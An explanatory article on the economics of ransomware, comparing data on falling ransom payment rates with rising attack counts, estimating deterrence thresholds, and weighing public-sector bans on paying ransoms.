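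Three of the four data collectors report a steep fall in the share of victims who pay. Coveware's annual average has dropped from about 77% to 24%, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, but Sophos finds that the share has stayed around half for four years. Victims whose files are locked may be paying about as often as before, while those who face only a threat of publication increasingly refuse. Chainalysis reports a fall from 62.8% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, with 50% more attacks and roughly the same number of payments. But those changes would lower the share only to about 42%, so the two years may not be fully comparable.

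### Fewer payments, more attacks

Ransomware attacks have not fallen so far, even though fewer victims are paying. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims listed on gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter on record. The number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports a count of 2,627 by the research firm Comparitech, up 61% from a year earlier.

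These counts rely on criminals' own claims. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks, and one gang apparently posted a batch of old cases in July. Also, if gangs name only victims who haven't paid, a fall in the payment rate from 62.8% to 28% would nearly double the number of names with no increase in attacks. Falling payment rates can't explain much of the latest rise, though, because Coveware's rate was already 20% at the end of 2025.

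The deterrence threshold helps to explain why gangs carry on. Publishing stolen files costs a gang almost nothing, so the threshold is roughly the cost of an attack divided by the payment the gang hopes for. Suppose an attack costs $10,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives a median payment of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026, and with payments of that size, attacks are profitable if more than about 7% of victims pay. The average payment was $1.88 million, because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep clients' records private. Using the average, the threshold is about 0.5%. The true cost of an attack is uncertain, but a refusal rate of about 80% has clearly not been enough to deter the gangs.

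Gangs seem to be earning less per attack. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques (études)* reports that total payments fell by 8% in 2025, to $820 million, while attacks rose by 50%. That is about 39% less per attack. But attacks may also take less effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Nord Security, who says that stealing data without encrypting it lets one group hit many victims with far less work. A new gang called The Gentlemen also gives its attackers 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%, so an attacker who used to keep 75% now earns as much from five ransoms as he did from six of the same size.

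Another explanation, from Nord Security, is that police action against large gangs held attacks down in 2025 and the business is now recovering. That is hard to reconcile with the 50% rise Chainalysis found for the same year. Some have speculated, based on Comparitech's figures, that AI is making attacks faster and more effective. None of these accounts shows whether there would have been even more attacks if victims had kept paying at the old rate.

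Gangs have changed whom they attack and what they threaten. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap mass attacks on medium-sized firms and expensive attacks on large ones. Akira specialises in the mass attacks and locks its victims' machines completely. It gets paid in nearly 19% of its public cases in the Ransomnews collection, compared with about 14% for all gangs since 2018. Other gangs extort the victim's customers. The South African company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to get ransoms from them too. The Coveware specialist knows of a victim who had to pay eight times.

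A single company can expect little protection from deciding to refuse. Veeam describes two casino companies that hackers hit within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost about $100 million. With those losses, refusing is the better policy only if r, the share of gangs willing to attack a known payer that would also attack a known refuser, is below 15%. Gangs can seldom see a company's policy before they break in, so for one company r is probably close to 1. If a company that paid once had to pay eight times in all, it would lose $120 million, and refusing would be better even if it deterred nobody. For victims as a whole, r should be much lower, because most gangs would presumably find other work if almost nobody paid. How much lower is not yet known, because payment rates haven't fallen far enough to test it.

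### Banning payments

A law against paying could solve part of the visibility problem, since gangs can read it before they choose a target. It also works like Schelling's enforceable bet, by penalizing victims who pay. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect. He thinks such laws may just drive negotiations underground and turn desperate families into criminals.

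The ransomware payment bans under discussion mostly cover public bodies. North Carolina forbids its public bodies to pay, and the British government has proposed a public-sector ban to deter attacks and protect taxpayers. DCOD says laws in both places have encouraged organisations to make their refusals official, but it describes the British ban as in force in one passage and as a proposal in another. It also says that better backups reduced payments over the same years, and it doesn't compare bodies under a ban with similar ones elsewhere. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and in similar states, before and after the law, using incidents that victims reported.

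Such a ban could change behaviour a great deal if organisations obeyed it, because many victims pay. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government bodies with encrypted data paid, more than in any other sector. Refusing will still hurt victims when it fails to deter an attack. The Berlin state government publicly turned down a demand for about $2.3 million in 2026, and the gang Rhysida published more than five terabytes of its data, including citizens' personal information.

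The effect on everyone else depends on how gangs choose their victims. Suppose public bodies make up a tenth of a gang's targets, and 30% of both public and private targets pay. If the gang attacks whatever computers it can get into, a ban that stops every public body from paying lowers the share of targets that pay only to 27%, which is unlikely to stop the gang. If it picks its targets, it can attack private firms instead of public bodies, as Argentina's guerrillas did when the government refused to make concessions.
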